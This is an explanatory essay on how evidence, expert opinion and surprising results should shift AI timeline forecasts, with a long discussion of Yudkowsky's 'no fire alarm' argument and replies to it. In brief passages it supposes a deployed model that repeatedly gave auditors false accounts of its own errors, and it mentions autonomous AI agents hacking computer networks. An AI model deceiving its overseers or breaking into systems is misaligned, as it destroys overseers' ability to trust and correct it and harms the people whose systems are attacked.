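# How public signals, expert opinion and surprising results should change AI timeline forecasts

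## What it means to update a timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Most people mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters have been making and revising such predictions for decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In November 2026 some of the best-known forecasters brought their dates forward by years, largely because of a single report on the pace of research at one company. People disagree about which events justify a revision and how large it should be.

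### Timelines as distributions

Careful forecasters spread probability over many dates, including the far future, and leave some for never. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, put 10% on AI fully automating an AI company's coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% only by 2085 (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). Somebody who hears only the median, 2032, will probably picture the early 2030s and miss the 10% chance that it happens within eighteen months and the 10% chance that it takes some sixty years or longer.

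An update can also change a forecast without moving its median. In the same post, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept his median but raised his probabilities for both early and late outcomes, to about 9% for drastic change by the end of 2026 and about 6% for still no AGI in 2050.

News stories have misreported timeline updates by confusing one kind of estimate with another. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario set in the year its authors then thought most likely. A most likely year is a mode, and in a distribution with a long right tail the mode falls earlier than the median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 at the time, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. The Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with the output of a new model and reported the difference as a change of mind. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo,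 although it came from Lifland's settings. Lifland explains these errors in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

Forecasters sometimes name a year without giving a probability. Anthropic, for example, has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that some of the company's wording suggests a probability above 50% and some of it does not.

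Experts normally give wide distributions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from a standing panel known as LEAP. About half of the total variation in the experts' answers came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between them.

### Which milestone

A probability distribution over dates needs a clearly defined event, and "AGI" isn't one unless somebody defines it. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. The change in wording moved the median by 69 years, even though the two descriptions sound similar.

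The *State of AI Report* for 2026, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could grade that prediction a year later. LEAP's organisers define AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

The AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using the word and defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to do. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder this way, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The second milestone also requires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A company could have AI that writes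 all its code while people still decide what is worth trying.

| Milestone | Wording | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Kokotajlo's median in April 2026: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo and colleagues) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | November 2026: likely during 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
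| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026: 35% to 65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | Spring 2026: median 2050 (Lee) |

The coding forecast in the table is older than the one for researchers. An AI that can replace the researchers can also replace the coders, so the November forecasts imply an earlier date for both.

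The gap between the AI Futures Project's 2027 and the experts' 2050 doesn't measure how much they disagree, because the two groups were forecasting different things at different times. The LEAP panel answered in April and May, months before the news that changed the others' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after AGI arrives. Some real disagreement surely remains, but it is easier to see where people share a definition. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the AI Futures Project calls it "likely".

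Forecasts can also be conditional. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. If governments agreed to halt large training runs, that forecast should barely change, but a forecast of what will actually happen should move years later.

A summary can leave out even a precise milestone. In November Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, would be happening in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) opens with that remark. But his group put the odds of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at about one in three, at the lower end.

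### The size of an update

Bayes' rule gives the size of an update, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1:4. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets out:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

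Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI by the end of 2030, then sees a new result that they judge twice as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds go from 1:4 to 1:2 and the probability rises to 33%. A second result of the same strength would raise it to 50%, and a third to 67%. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends taking logarithms, so that pieces of evidence add up and each has a fixed strength whatever the starting point. This works only if the pieces are independent, so ten newspaper articles about one laboratory result should be counted as one piece of evidence.

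People's updated forecasts still depend on where they started. Someone who began at 2% and accepts the same likelihood ratio of 2 ends up at about 4%, despite agreeing with the person now at 33% about how strong the evidence is.

Now suppose a company stages a spectacular demonstration, but would have staged much the same one whether AGI was four years away or forty. The evidence is equally likely under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1:4, however dramatic the demonstration was.

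A surprising result does not by itself show how far to move a timeline. Three months before the November update, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by that month. A report from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, then implied a speed-up of about that size. Such an unlikely outcome is a reason to distrust the model. To decide how far to move a timeline, a forecaster has to ask how much more often such a speed-up occurs in futures where AI researchers soon replace human ones than in futures where they do not. In this case it is plausibly much more often, since AI speeding up AI research is the process that would lead to that replacement.

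With a full distribution, the forecaster updates every period at once. The forecaster at 20% by the end of 2030 might give 30% to 2031 to 2040 and 50% to later or never. Suppose the evidence had a 40% chance of appearing if AGI comes by the end of 2030, 25% if it comes in the following decade, and 17% otherwise. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling to total 100% gives about 33%, 31% and 35%. If the middle share is spread evenly over its decade, this one moderately informative result moves the median from the end of 2040 to 2036, but still leaves about a 35% chance of later or never.

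These likelihoods are judgements that nobody can look up. The rule's practical use is to make people state them, including how far they would lower the forecast if the evidence failed to appear. The principle of conservation of expected evidence requires them to lower it in that case.

### Kinds of signal

Some likelihoods are much easier to judge than others, and a good deal depends on where the evidence comes from.

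Measured capabilities are the most orderly kind of evidence. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which was one of several reasons his median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. But forecasters can disagree about what likelihood ratio to assign to even a clean measurement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two people can expect the same scores on standard tests and still hold different timelines, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor proxy for general ability.

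It is harder to judge how much a single result should change a forecast. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%. The proof may mean that superintelligence is close, or the skill behind it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The likelihood ratio depends on how probable the proof was if the skill is that narrow.

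Incidents are events in which AI causes harm or nearly does. For example, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) mentions hacks by autonomous AI agents earlier that year.

Other people's forecasts are social evidence about facts a forecaster cannot check. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that these forecasts deserve at least some weight. If nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would come by then. So the fact that some people there do expect it has to count a little in favor of it coming by then.

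Insiders report on things outsiders cannot see. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that its models' scores on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mother Jones reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence before publication, so most readers must judge the researchers and their access instead of the data.

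Revenue and market prices also bear on timelines. Revenue is fairly direct evidence. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, and the AI Futures Project counts such growth towards shorter timelines. Market prices are less direct evidence. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the falls clustered around releases after which the AGI date on a public forecasting site moved earlier.

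Investors seem to have reacted to something, but it is hard to say what. On the simplest theory, interest rates should rise, because people who expect to be much richer soon, or who fear they will not be alive, have less reason to save. The observed fall could mean lower expected growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. It could also mean that AI profits go to wealthy households that buy safe bonds, and Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot decide between such explanations. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep private but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. A forecaster can hardly assign a likelihood ratio to a price change without knowing which way news of AI progress should move the price.

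### Nearness, danger and the social cost of acting

A single event can be evidence on three separate questions: whether powerful AI is near, whether it would be dangerous if built, and whether people can act on their worry about it without losing standing among colleagues, voters or investors. Each question has its own hypotheses, so the event has a separate likelihood ratio for each.

Suppose engineers discover that a model that has been on sale for a year has regularly given auditors false accounts of its own errors. The discovery does not make the model more capable, and it is about as likely in a world with AGI in 2030 as in a world with AGI in 2050, so it should not change a timeline. But it is much more likely if current training methods tend to produce deceptive systems than if they do not, so it should raise the estimate of danger. The Riemann proof is nearly the reverse case, because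 it is evidence about what AI can do but provides very little evidence about whether a more capable system would follow instructions.

Real incidents usually provide evidence about both how near advanced AI is and how dangerous it is. For example, when an AI agent breaks into a computer network, the break-in may reveal a skill that nobody had measured, which is evidence of nearness, and a failure of control, which is evidence of danger.

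Public reactions to an incident may change what people feel able to say more than what they believe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to the 2026 hacks by calling for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump rejected it. A civil servant who already thought advanced AI was near and dangerous would learn only a little more about either from that exchange, but might well find it easier to raise the subject at work. In this debate, a "fire alarm" is an event that makes such talk acceptable to everyone, and after which everyone knows that everyone else knows it is acceptable. Without one, a person can put a 33% chance on AGI by 2030, expect it to be dangerous and still keep quiet in meetings, and colleagues may mistake the silence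 for a low estimate.

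## The argument that there is no fire alarm for AGI

The best-known explanation of that silence is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to work full-time on the dangers of advanced AI. He was answering people who thought AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work on it yet. He thought they were in effect waiting for an event that would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start, and he argued that there would be no such event.

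### The steps of the argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who see an ambiguous sign of danger hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish.
2. A fire alarm gets people moving by creating common knowledge that it is acceptable to leave: everyone knows it, and knows that everyone else does. It does not need to be strong evidence of a fire.
3. Until AGI exists, every sign that it is near will be open to dispute.
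4. A disputed sign cannot create common knowledge that it is time to act.
5. Therefore anyone who waits for an alarm before preparing for AGI will wait too long.

Yudkowsky argues that smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. He could not recall ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people file out calmly when an alarm rings and hesitate when they see smoke, so something other than the probability of fire must explain the difference.

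People who hesitate to act on the possibility of AGI often say they are too uncertain. Yudkowsky offers a way to check whether uncertainty is the reason. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance within some number of years, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on, can imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on the right policy at that probability. If acting would then seem easy, the probability was not the obstacle, because it is the same in both cases.

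He also doubts that a clearer warning would do much for institutions that are handling the problem badly now. He argues, for example, that a country careless enough to protect its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not suddenly become careful when a hundred million of those passwords leak.

The fire in this analogy is the arrival of AGI. Yudkowsky had argued elsewhere that AGI would be dangerous, and here he largely takes that for granted. So the alarm he thinks will never ring is one that would signal that AGI is near, not that it is dangerous.

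### The smoke-filled room

The claim that people hold back for fear of looking foolish rests largely on an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a vent. Some were alone, some sat with two actors who pretended not to care, and the rest sat in eight groups of three real participants.

| Who was in the room | Result |
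|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% reported the smoke |
| One student with two unconcerned actors | 10% reported the smoke |
| Three students, no actors | Somebody reported the smoke in 38% of groups |

The real groups did worse than their reporting rate suggests, because any of the three students in a group could have reported the smoke. If each had behaved like the students who were alone, the chance of all three staying put would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. About 98% of the groups would then have reported the smoke, but only three of the eight did. Of the 24 students in all eight groups, one reported it within the first four minutes and only two more before the experiment ended, although the smoke grew thick enough to make people cough.

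A group would do about as badly if each member independently had about a 15% chance of reporting. Eight groups are too few to estimate that chance precisely, but being with others seems to have cut a student's chance of reporting from 75% to near the 10% that Latané and Darley found when the others were actors.

Yudkowsky explains this as pluralistic ignorance. Each student tries to look calm while glancing at the others, and mistakes their feigned calm for real confidence. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, points out in a reply to Yudkowsky that Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, that people who see others relaxing fail to interpret the smoke as a danger. The students who stayed in the room did tend to say they had decided it probably wasn't smoke.

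Latané and Darley's explanation is that the student comes to think there is less danger, whereas Yudkowsky's is that the student is still worried and hides it. The experiment cannot distinguish between them, because the actors gave the student both an audience to feel embarrassed in front of and a reason to think there was no fire. The difference matters for AI because better evidence might be enough to move people who have honestly misread the situation, but people who are embarrassed would also need to know that speaking up was safe.

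### Bystanders since 1968

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 experimental results from more than 7,700 participants and found that people help less when others are present, by 0.35 standard deviations on average. That effect is fairly modest, and much smaller than the smoke experiment would suggest. It was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, and when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to do nothing. Fischer and colleagues suggest that danger weakens the effect because people recognise dangerous emergencies faster and more clearly.

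The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment led by Peter Fischer in which a passive bystander discouraged people from helping much less when the danger was greater. Participants watched a man on video turn aggressive towards a woman, and could go to help her. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with an actor who shrugged and refused to get involved. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

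According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, the bystander effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can reverse, making people more likely to act when others are present. Fischer and colleagues themselves limit that finding to certain dangerous emergencies.

Bystanders seem to help much more often outside the laboratory. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed surveillance video of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%. Earlier field studies had found intervention rates from 11% to 74%, but most of them relied on official case files or on observers in bars, who can easily miss interventions. Philpot and colleagues also counted mild interventions, such as a calming gesture.

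Philpot and colleagues' finding is compatible with the smoke experiment, because they measured whether anybody helped and did not test whether each person became less likely to help when others were present. Their videos showed about 16 bystanders on average. If each of 16 people had only a 15% chance of acting, as in the smoke groups, and they decided independently, at least one would act 93% of the time.

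Greater danger seems to make bystanders more likely to intervene in the laboratory, but it is less clear whether it does so in the street. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* (2025) cites research by Lindegaard and colleagues in which the danger of an incident made no difference to whether anyone intervened. However, a street fight is easy to recognise as a fight whether or not it is dangerous.

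The smoke experiment is a better comparison for AI than a victim in the street. A victim may need only one helper, and people have been warning about AI since well before 2017. Governments and companies usually act when many people agree, so it matters how strongly the presence of others inhibits each person. The laboratory results suggest that this inhibition is strongest when nobody is sure what they are seeing, and Yudkowsky thinks people will be unsure about AGI almost until it arrives. If the signs became as obvious as a street fight, this research would give much less reason to expect people not to act.

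### Why experts might not see it coming

Yudkowsky begins his case that the signs will stay ambiguous with two historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks an expert who cannot yet see how to do something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two. If he is right, the expert's pessimism is about equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

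Most people are in a worse position to forecast than Wright or Fermi were. A project succeeds when the people on it know enough, even if the average researcher in the field does not. Outsiders tend to judge the remaining difficulty by their own knowledge, which is weak evidence about what the best-informed people can do. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi could see how to build it. A physicist outside the project could still have thought nuclear energy was fifty years away while the reactor was running.

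Researchers also tend to judge future progress by the tools they have now. In 2017, many of them stressed how much work it took to get an AI system to do anything impressive. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a single graduate student with 2017 tools could match in a week everything the whole field could do with neural networks back then. The most common answer was five years. If tools improve that quickly, the difficulty of this year's work is a poor guide to how hard the same work will be in five years. Researchers will also always find their work difficult, because companies pay the best of them to work on whatever is still hard.

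According to Yudkowsky, leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed really intelligent in conversation. He thought none of these would happen until AGI had arrived or very nearly had, so none could serve as a warning.

Yudkowsky's last piece of evidence is an exchange at a conference, where a panel of well-known AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive accomplishment that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. One was a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can use common sense to work out what a pronoun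 refers to. AI systems were then scoring between 50% and 60%, and within a few months one had reached about 70%.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's long timelines weren't based on a real model of progress, because anyone who knows enough to rule out AGI for decades should easily be able to make several predictions about the next two years.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because naming the least impressive impossible thing requires finding the exact limit of what AI will be able to do, where it is hardest to be confident. Someone can be sure that a child will not run a marathon next month without knowing the longest distance the child could run. The panellists also had reason to be cautious in public. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was in the room, and Yudkowsky jokes that Hassabis would have had his company do anything they named that was not impossible enough. So the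 silence may have come partly from the fear of looking foolish that the essay discusses. Still, the panellists had just been so confident about the next several decades that one might expect them to have given more than two examples.

### The dispute over Wright and Fermi

The philosopher Toby Ord used the same historical cases in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He wrote that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, but not to bet our lives against it. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), a reply to both writers, largely accepts their conclusions but argues that the cases are less clear than they imply.

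The story about Wright comes from Wright himself, who in 1908, when he was already famous, recalled a remark he had made to his brother seven years earlier. As Aird points out, he made the remark in private, and once in many years of work on flying machines, so it may tell us little about the forecasts that experts publish. He could simply have been discouraged at the time.

Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when asked what he meant, said 10%. Most people would take "remote" to mean a much lower probability. A good forecaster's 10% predictions should come true one time in ten, so nobody can tell whether this one was a mistake without a larger sample of Fermi's forecasts.

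In the discussion under Aird's post, critics answered that the correction does not help much in practice. If experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, the public still cannot learn from them that a technology may be close. They added that a physicist who thought something was probably impossible three years before he did it himself was clearly missing most of what he needed to know.

Ord and Yudkowsky also both mention Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". His dismissal set Leo Szilard thinking, and almost at once Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Aird first suggested that this direct connection made Rutherford's error less surprising. A critic replied that it made the future look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have expected to provoke the discovery, and Aird partly conceded the point. Rutherford may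 also have been playing down an idea that he knew to be dangerous, in which case his statement was not a sincere forecast.

The nuclear comparison has a further problem. Most of the world learned about atomic bombs from the news of Hiroshima because governments had built them in wartime secrecy, whereas AI research in 2020 was fairly open. Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, replied to Aird that what matters is how open the research will be when the decisive advances come, and he thought it would probably be closed by then. Later events partly support his prediction. In 2026, METR had to send people to work inside Anthropic to measure the pace of research there.

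Even if every story were exactly true, the examples may be unrepresentative, because writers who want examples of failed forecasts will find a few whatever the usual record is. Aird argues in Bayesian terms that four such cases are almost as likely to exist if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time. Kokotajlo replied that hand-picked cases are still evidence if they come from a short list. He argued that flight and nuclear weapons would both be on most people's list of the hundred most important technologies, so if those two surprised nearly the whole world, the chance that another important technology will do so is at least 2%.

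This weakens Yudkowsky's argument more than Ord's. Ord only needs to show that a confident dismissal is not safe to rely on, and one good case is enough for that. Yudkowsky claims that expert pessimism is almost uninformative. To support that, he would have to show that experts are about as pessimistic shortly before a breakthrough as they are long before it, and someone would need to count the breakthroughs that experts did see coming. Suppose experts call a technology remote 90% of the time when it is decades away and 45% of the time when it is two years away. They would often be badly wrong, but their pessimism would still double the odds that the technology was decades away rather than two years away.

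### Do fire alarms work this way?

Grace mostly accepts that people are less cautious than they should be because they don't want to look afraid, but she disagrees about what fire alarms do.

People often ignore fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, and left readily when a person in a vest told them to. Grace also collected tweets about ignored alarms, and she describes the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some of the diners had apparently wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving.

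This evidence is thin. The films show only a handful of people, and people rarely tweet about alarms that everyone obeyed. Grace acknowledges that the alarm in the Woolworths fire may have come too late. But even a few failures count against a theory that depends on common knowledge. If people sometimes stay put when an alarm rings, someone who hears one cannot be certain that the others think it is acceptable to leave, let alone that the others are certain of this too. The evidence is still compatible with a weaker theory, in which people leave once they are fairly confident that nobody will laugh at them.

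Grace also considers whether a fire alarm might create common knowledge of a small risk, say 1%. This could explain why people leave for an alarm but not for smoke. Someone who privately thinks there is a 5% chance of fire may worry that others think it is close to zero, while a 1% risk that everyone openly accepts is easy to act on. She finds this unlikely in practice, because hardly anyone has any idea what probability of fire an alarm implies.

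She guesses that alarms work in several more ordinary ways. They wake people up and alert those in other parts of the building who have seen no smoke. They also give nervous people an excuse to leave that doesn't depend on their own judgement. In schools and dormitories, people leave because an authority requires it and because the noise is unbearable.

Most of these have equivalents for AI, and they come in degrees. Someone worried about AI can cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. That is easier to defend in a meeting than a personal fear of AI, even though no single survey will convince everyone.

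Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone chooses the threshold long before there is any smoke, when being cautious is not embarrassing, and everyone else follows the rule. A government or a university could likewise get people to agree in advance to treat some AI development as an alarm, even if Yudkowsky is right, as he may well be, that no technical development will be alarming in itself.

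Finally, she argues that people have dealt with other risks without a fire alarm. Scientists were worried about damage to the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, started with a few researchers and spread until the field held a conference about it at Asilomar, though some scientists kept objecting until the end. She thinks concern usually builds gradually, as it did in these cases.

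A reader could accept all of this and still find it alarming. If almost no risk comes with a fire alarm, then for almost every risk there is no moment when everyone knows it is time to act. The early response to COVID-19 was poor, global warming continues, and the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters were not prevented. Yudkowsky never said that other dangers had good alarms, so on this view Grace has shown that the problem he describes is common, which is no reason to worry less about it.

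The disasters in this rejoinder are hand-picked, like Yudkowsky and Ord's failed forecasts and Grace's successes. Neither the disasters nor the successes show how often gradual concern is enough. But gradual concern plainly needs time to work, and the ozone layer was thinning slowly enough for scientists to argue, investigate and persuade governments. Whether the same process can work for AGI depends on how far ahead people can see it coming.

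### The 20-sided die

In his essay, Yudkowsky predicted that people would remain roughly as uncertain as they were in 2017 until AGI was very near, because after each breakthrough they still would not know how many more were needed.

A forecast can be correct even if the expected wait never gets shorter. Suppose you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1. At the start, you should expect to need 20 rolls. After ten failures, you should still expect to need 20 more, because earlier rolls don't affect later ones. Just before the roll that produces the 1, you will expect to need 20 more, and you will be wrong by 19. Knowing this in advance doesn't let you make a better forecast.

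It is also consistent with Bayes' rule. Before the first roll, the expected finishing point is roll 20. There is a 5% chance of finishing at roll 1 and a 95% chance of failing, which moves the expected finish to roll 21. The weighted average is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 21 = 20.

If AGI were like the die, with a 5% chance of arriving each year and no warning, waiting for a better time to prepare would make no sense. The forecast would be the same every year, an average wait of 20 years, so anyone who thinks that is too far off to act on would still think so when AGI arrived. If preparation takes ten years, even someone who starts today has a 40% chance of being too late.

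The forecast stays the same only because you know how many sides the die has. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to have 20 or 100 sides. At first you should expect to need 60 rolls, the average of the two. After 40 failures, the die is about five times as likely to have 100 sides as 20, and you should expect to need about 87 more rolls. So if the rate of breakthroughs is uncertain, a long wait without AGI is a reason to forecast a later date.

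The comparison breaks down much more seriously if progress follows a trend that people can measure. Suppose that AGI requires AI to reach a certain time horizon, and that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. Then:

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Suppose AGI requires a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work, and the current horizon is 10 hours. With the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo adopted in April 2026, the horizon would reach 160 hours after four doublings, so AGI would be 16 months away. A year later, the horizon would be 80 hours and AGI would be four months away. Observers could see the remaining wait get shorter each month, unlike with the die, where they learn nothing until the end.

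Nobody knows the required horizon. If it could be either 160 or 2,560 hours, then AGI is either 16 or 32 months away, and you would find out which only after passing 160 hours. AGI might also need some ability that the time horizon doesn't measure and no trend predicts, in which case waiting for that ability could be much like rolling the die. Yudkowsky had this sort of ignorance in mind when he wrote that nobody could guess how many insights were missing. A sensible forecast today probably has to combine a trend that brings AGI visibly closer with some probability that the trend won't lead to AGI.

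When a trend can be measured, it can be reasonable to put off some of the preparation, provided you know how long the preparation takes and what measurement should make you start. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines astronomers spotting an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years. Anyone who seriously thought it was too early to act could produce a schedule of what to do and when. Yudkowsky suspected that the people putting off work on AGI had no such schedule.

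### How opinion had moved by late 2026

Forecasts have not behaved like the die. In a survey of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2017, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When researchers answered a similar question in 2023, the median answer was 2047, which was 24 years away. The expected wait had fallen by 20 years in about seven. Answers to such surveys vary a good deal with the wording, but this comparison was close to like-for-like. The forecasts shortened without any single event that everyone accepted as a sign.

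Yudkowsky also wrongly predicted that when AGI was almost ready, the heads of major AI research groups would still be writing articles calling it foolish to worry about the destruction of all life on Earth. Instead, Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026, and three rival companies backed him.

In other ways he did better. He said that an AI that seemed intelligent in conversation would be an AGI. AI systems now hold intelligent conversations, and people still disagree about whether AGI is one year away or twenty-five. This counts against his belief that conversational AI would arrive only at the very end, but it supports his broader claim that people will argue about every sign of AGI. They argued about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis too.

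Whether opinion stayed the same "until very near the end" depends on when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant very shortly beforehand, and that it might then become respectable to say AGI was ten years off. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks likely, and AGI follows soon afterwards, most of the change in opinion will have come in the last few years, and he will have been roughly right. He will have been wrong if AGI arrives in 2050, because researchers were already bringing their forecasts forward more than 25 years before that.

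Amodei's call for a slowdown is probably the closest thing to a fire alarm so far, and it gives worried officials the kind of cover that Grace describes. But everyone who heard about the call also heard that Trump and Huang had rejected it, so an official in Washington still cannot assume that colleagues will think acting is reasonable.

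## Other accounts of how danger becomes visible

That official could wait a long time for everyone to agree at once, but a society can notice danger in other ways. Concern can build slowly as people talk, or an accident can shock them into acting. People may also get used to each new sign and never become very worried. Or they can create an alarm by agreeing in advance on a measurement that will oblige them to act. The events of 2022 to 2026 test all four ideas, though imperfectly.

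### Gradual escalation

Grace replies to Yudkowsky that embarrassment slows people down but doesn't stop them. The evidence keeps changing, people keep discussing it, and each person can decide when to act. An event that freed everyone from embarrassment at once would speed this up, but she sees no reason to wait for one.

She describes how this usually happens when there is a strange smell. Someone asks, sounding only mildly curious, whether anyone else has noticed it. Another person sniffs and wonders if it is smoke, and somebody gets up to look. Each remark lets the speaker gauge how the others would react to a more serious one. Talk can also play down a possible danger. Grace was once in a city square abroad with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang, joked about it and moved on to other topics. She was still worried, so she quietly looked into it on her phone.

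The first person to leave a smoky building stakes their reputation on there being a fire. That gives everyone else a little more reason to believe there is one, and makes leaving look less odd. In time the people outside become a group with its own loyalties, and joining them takes no courage. Grace uses this to explain why people so often express fears loudly in public, which would be strange if fear were always shameful. The drawback is that a worry can become identified with one political side, as she thinks happened with climate change and COVID-19.

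The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on the earliest speakers. Suppose 100 people will each speak up once enough others have. The first needs nobody else to have spoken, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person speaks, which prompts the second, and eventually all 100 are speaking. But if the second person needs two others to have spoken, nobody follows the first. This crowd stays nearly silent, although it is almost as worried as the one in which everyone spoke.

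Grace doubts that people are mainly afraid of looking afraid. In another experiment by Latané and Darley, participants heard someone having a seizure in a different room. On average, those who thought nobody else could hear it reacted in less than a third of the time taken by those who thought others could, although the other listeners could not have seen them react. Grace also finds it hard to wear a cape in public and lists correcting a professor's equation in front of a class as a similar case, though neither would make anyone look frightened. So she uses a broader word, "groupstruck", for anyone held back in any way by being observed.

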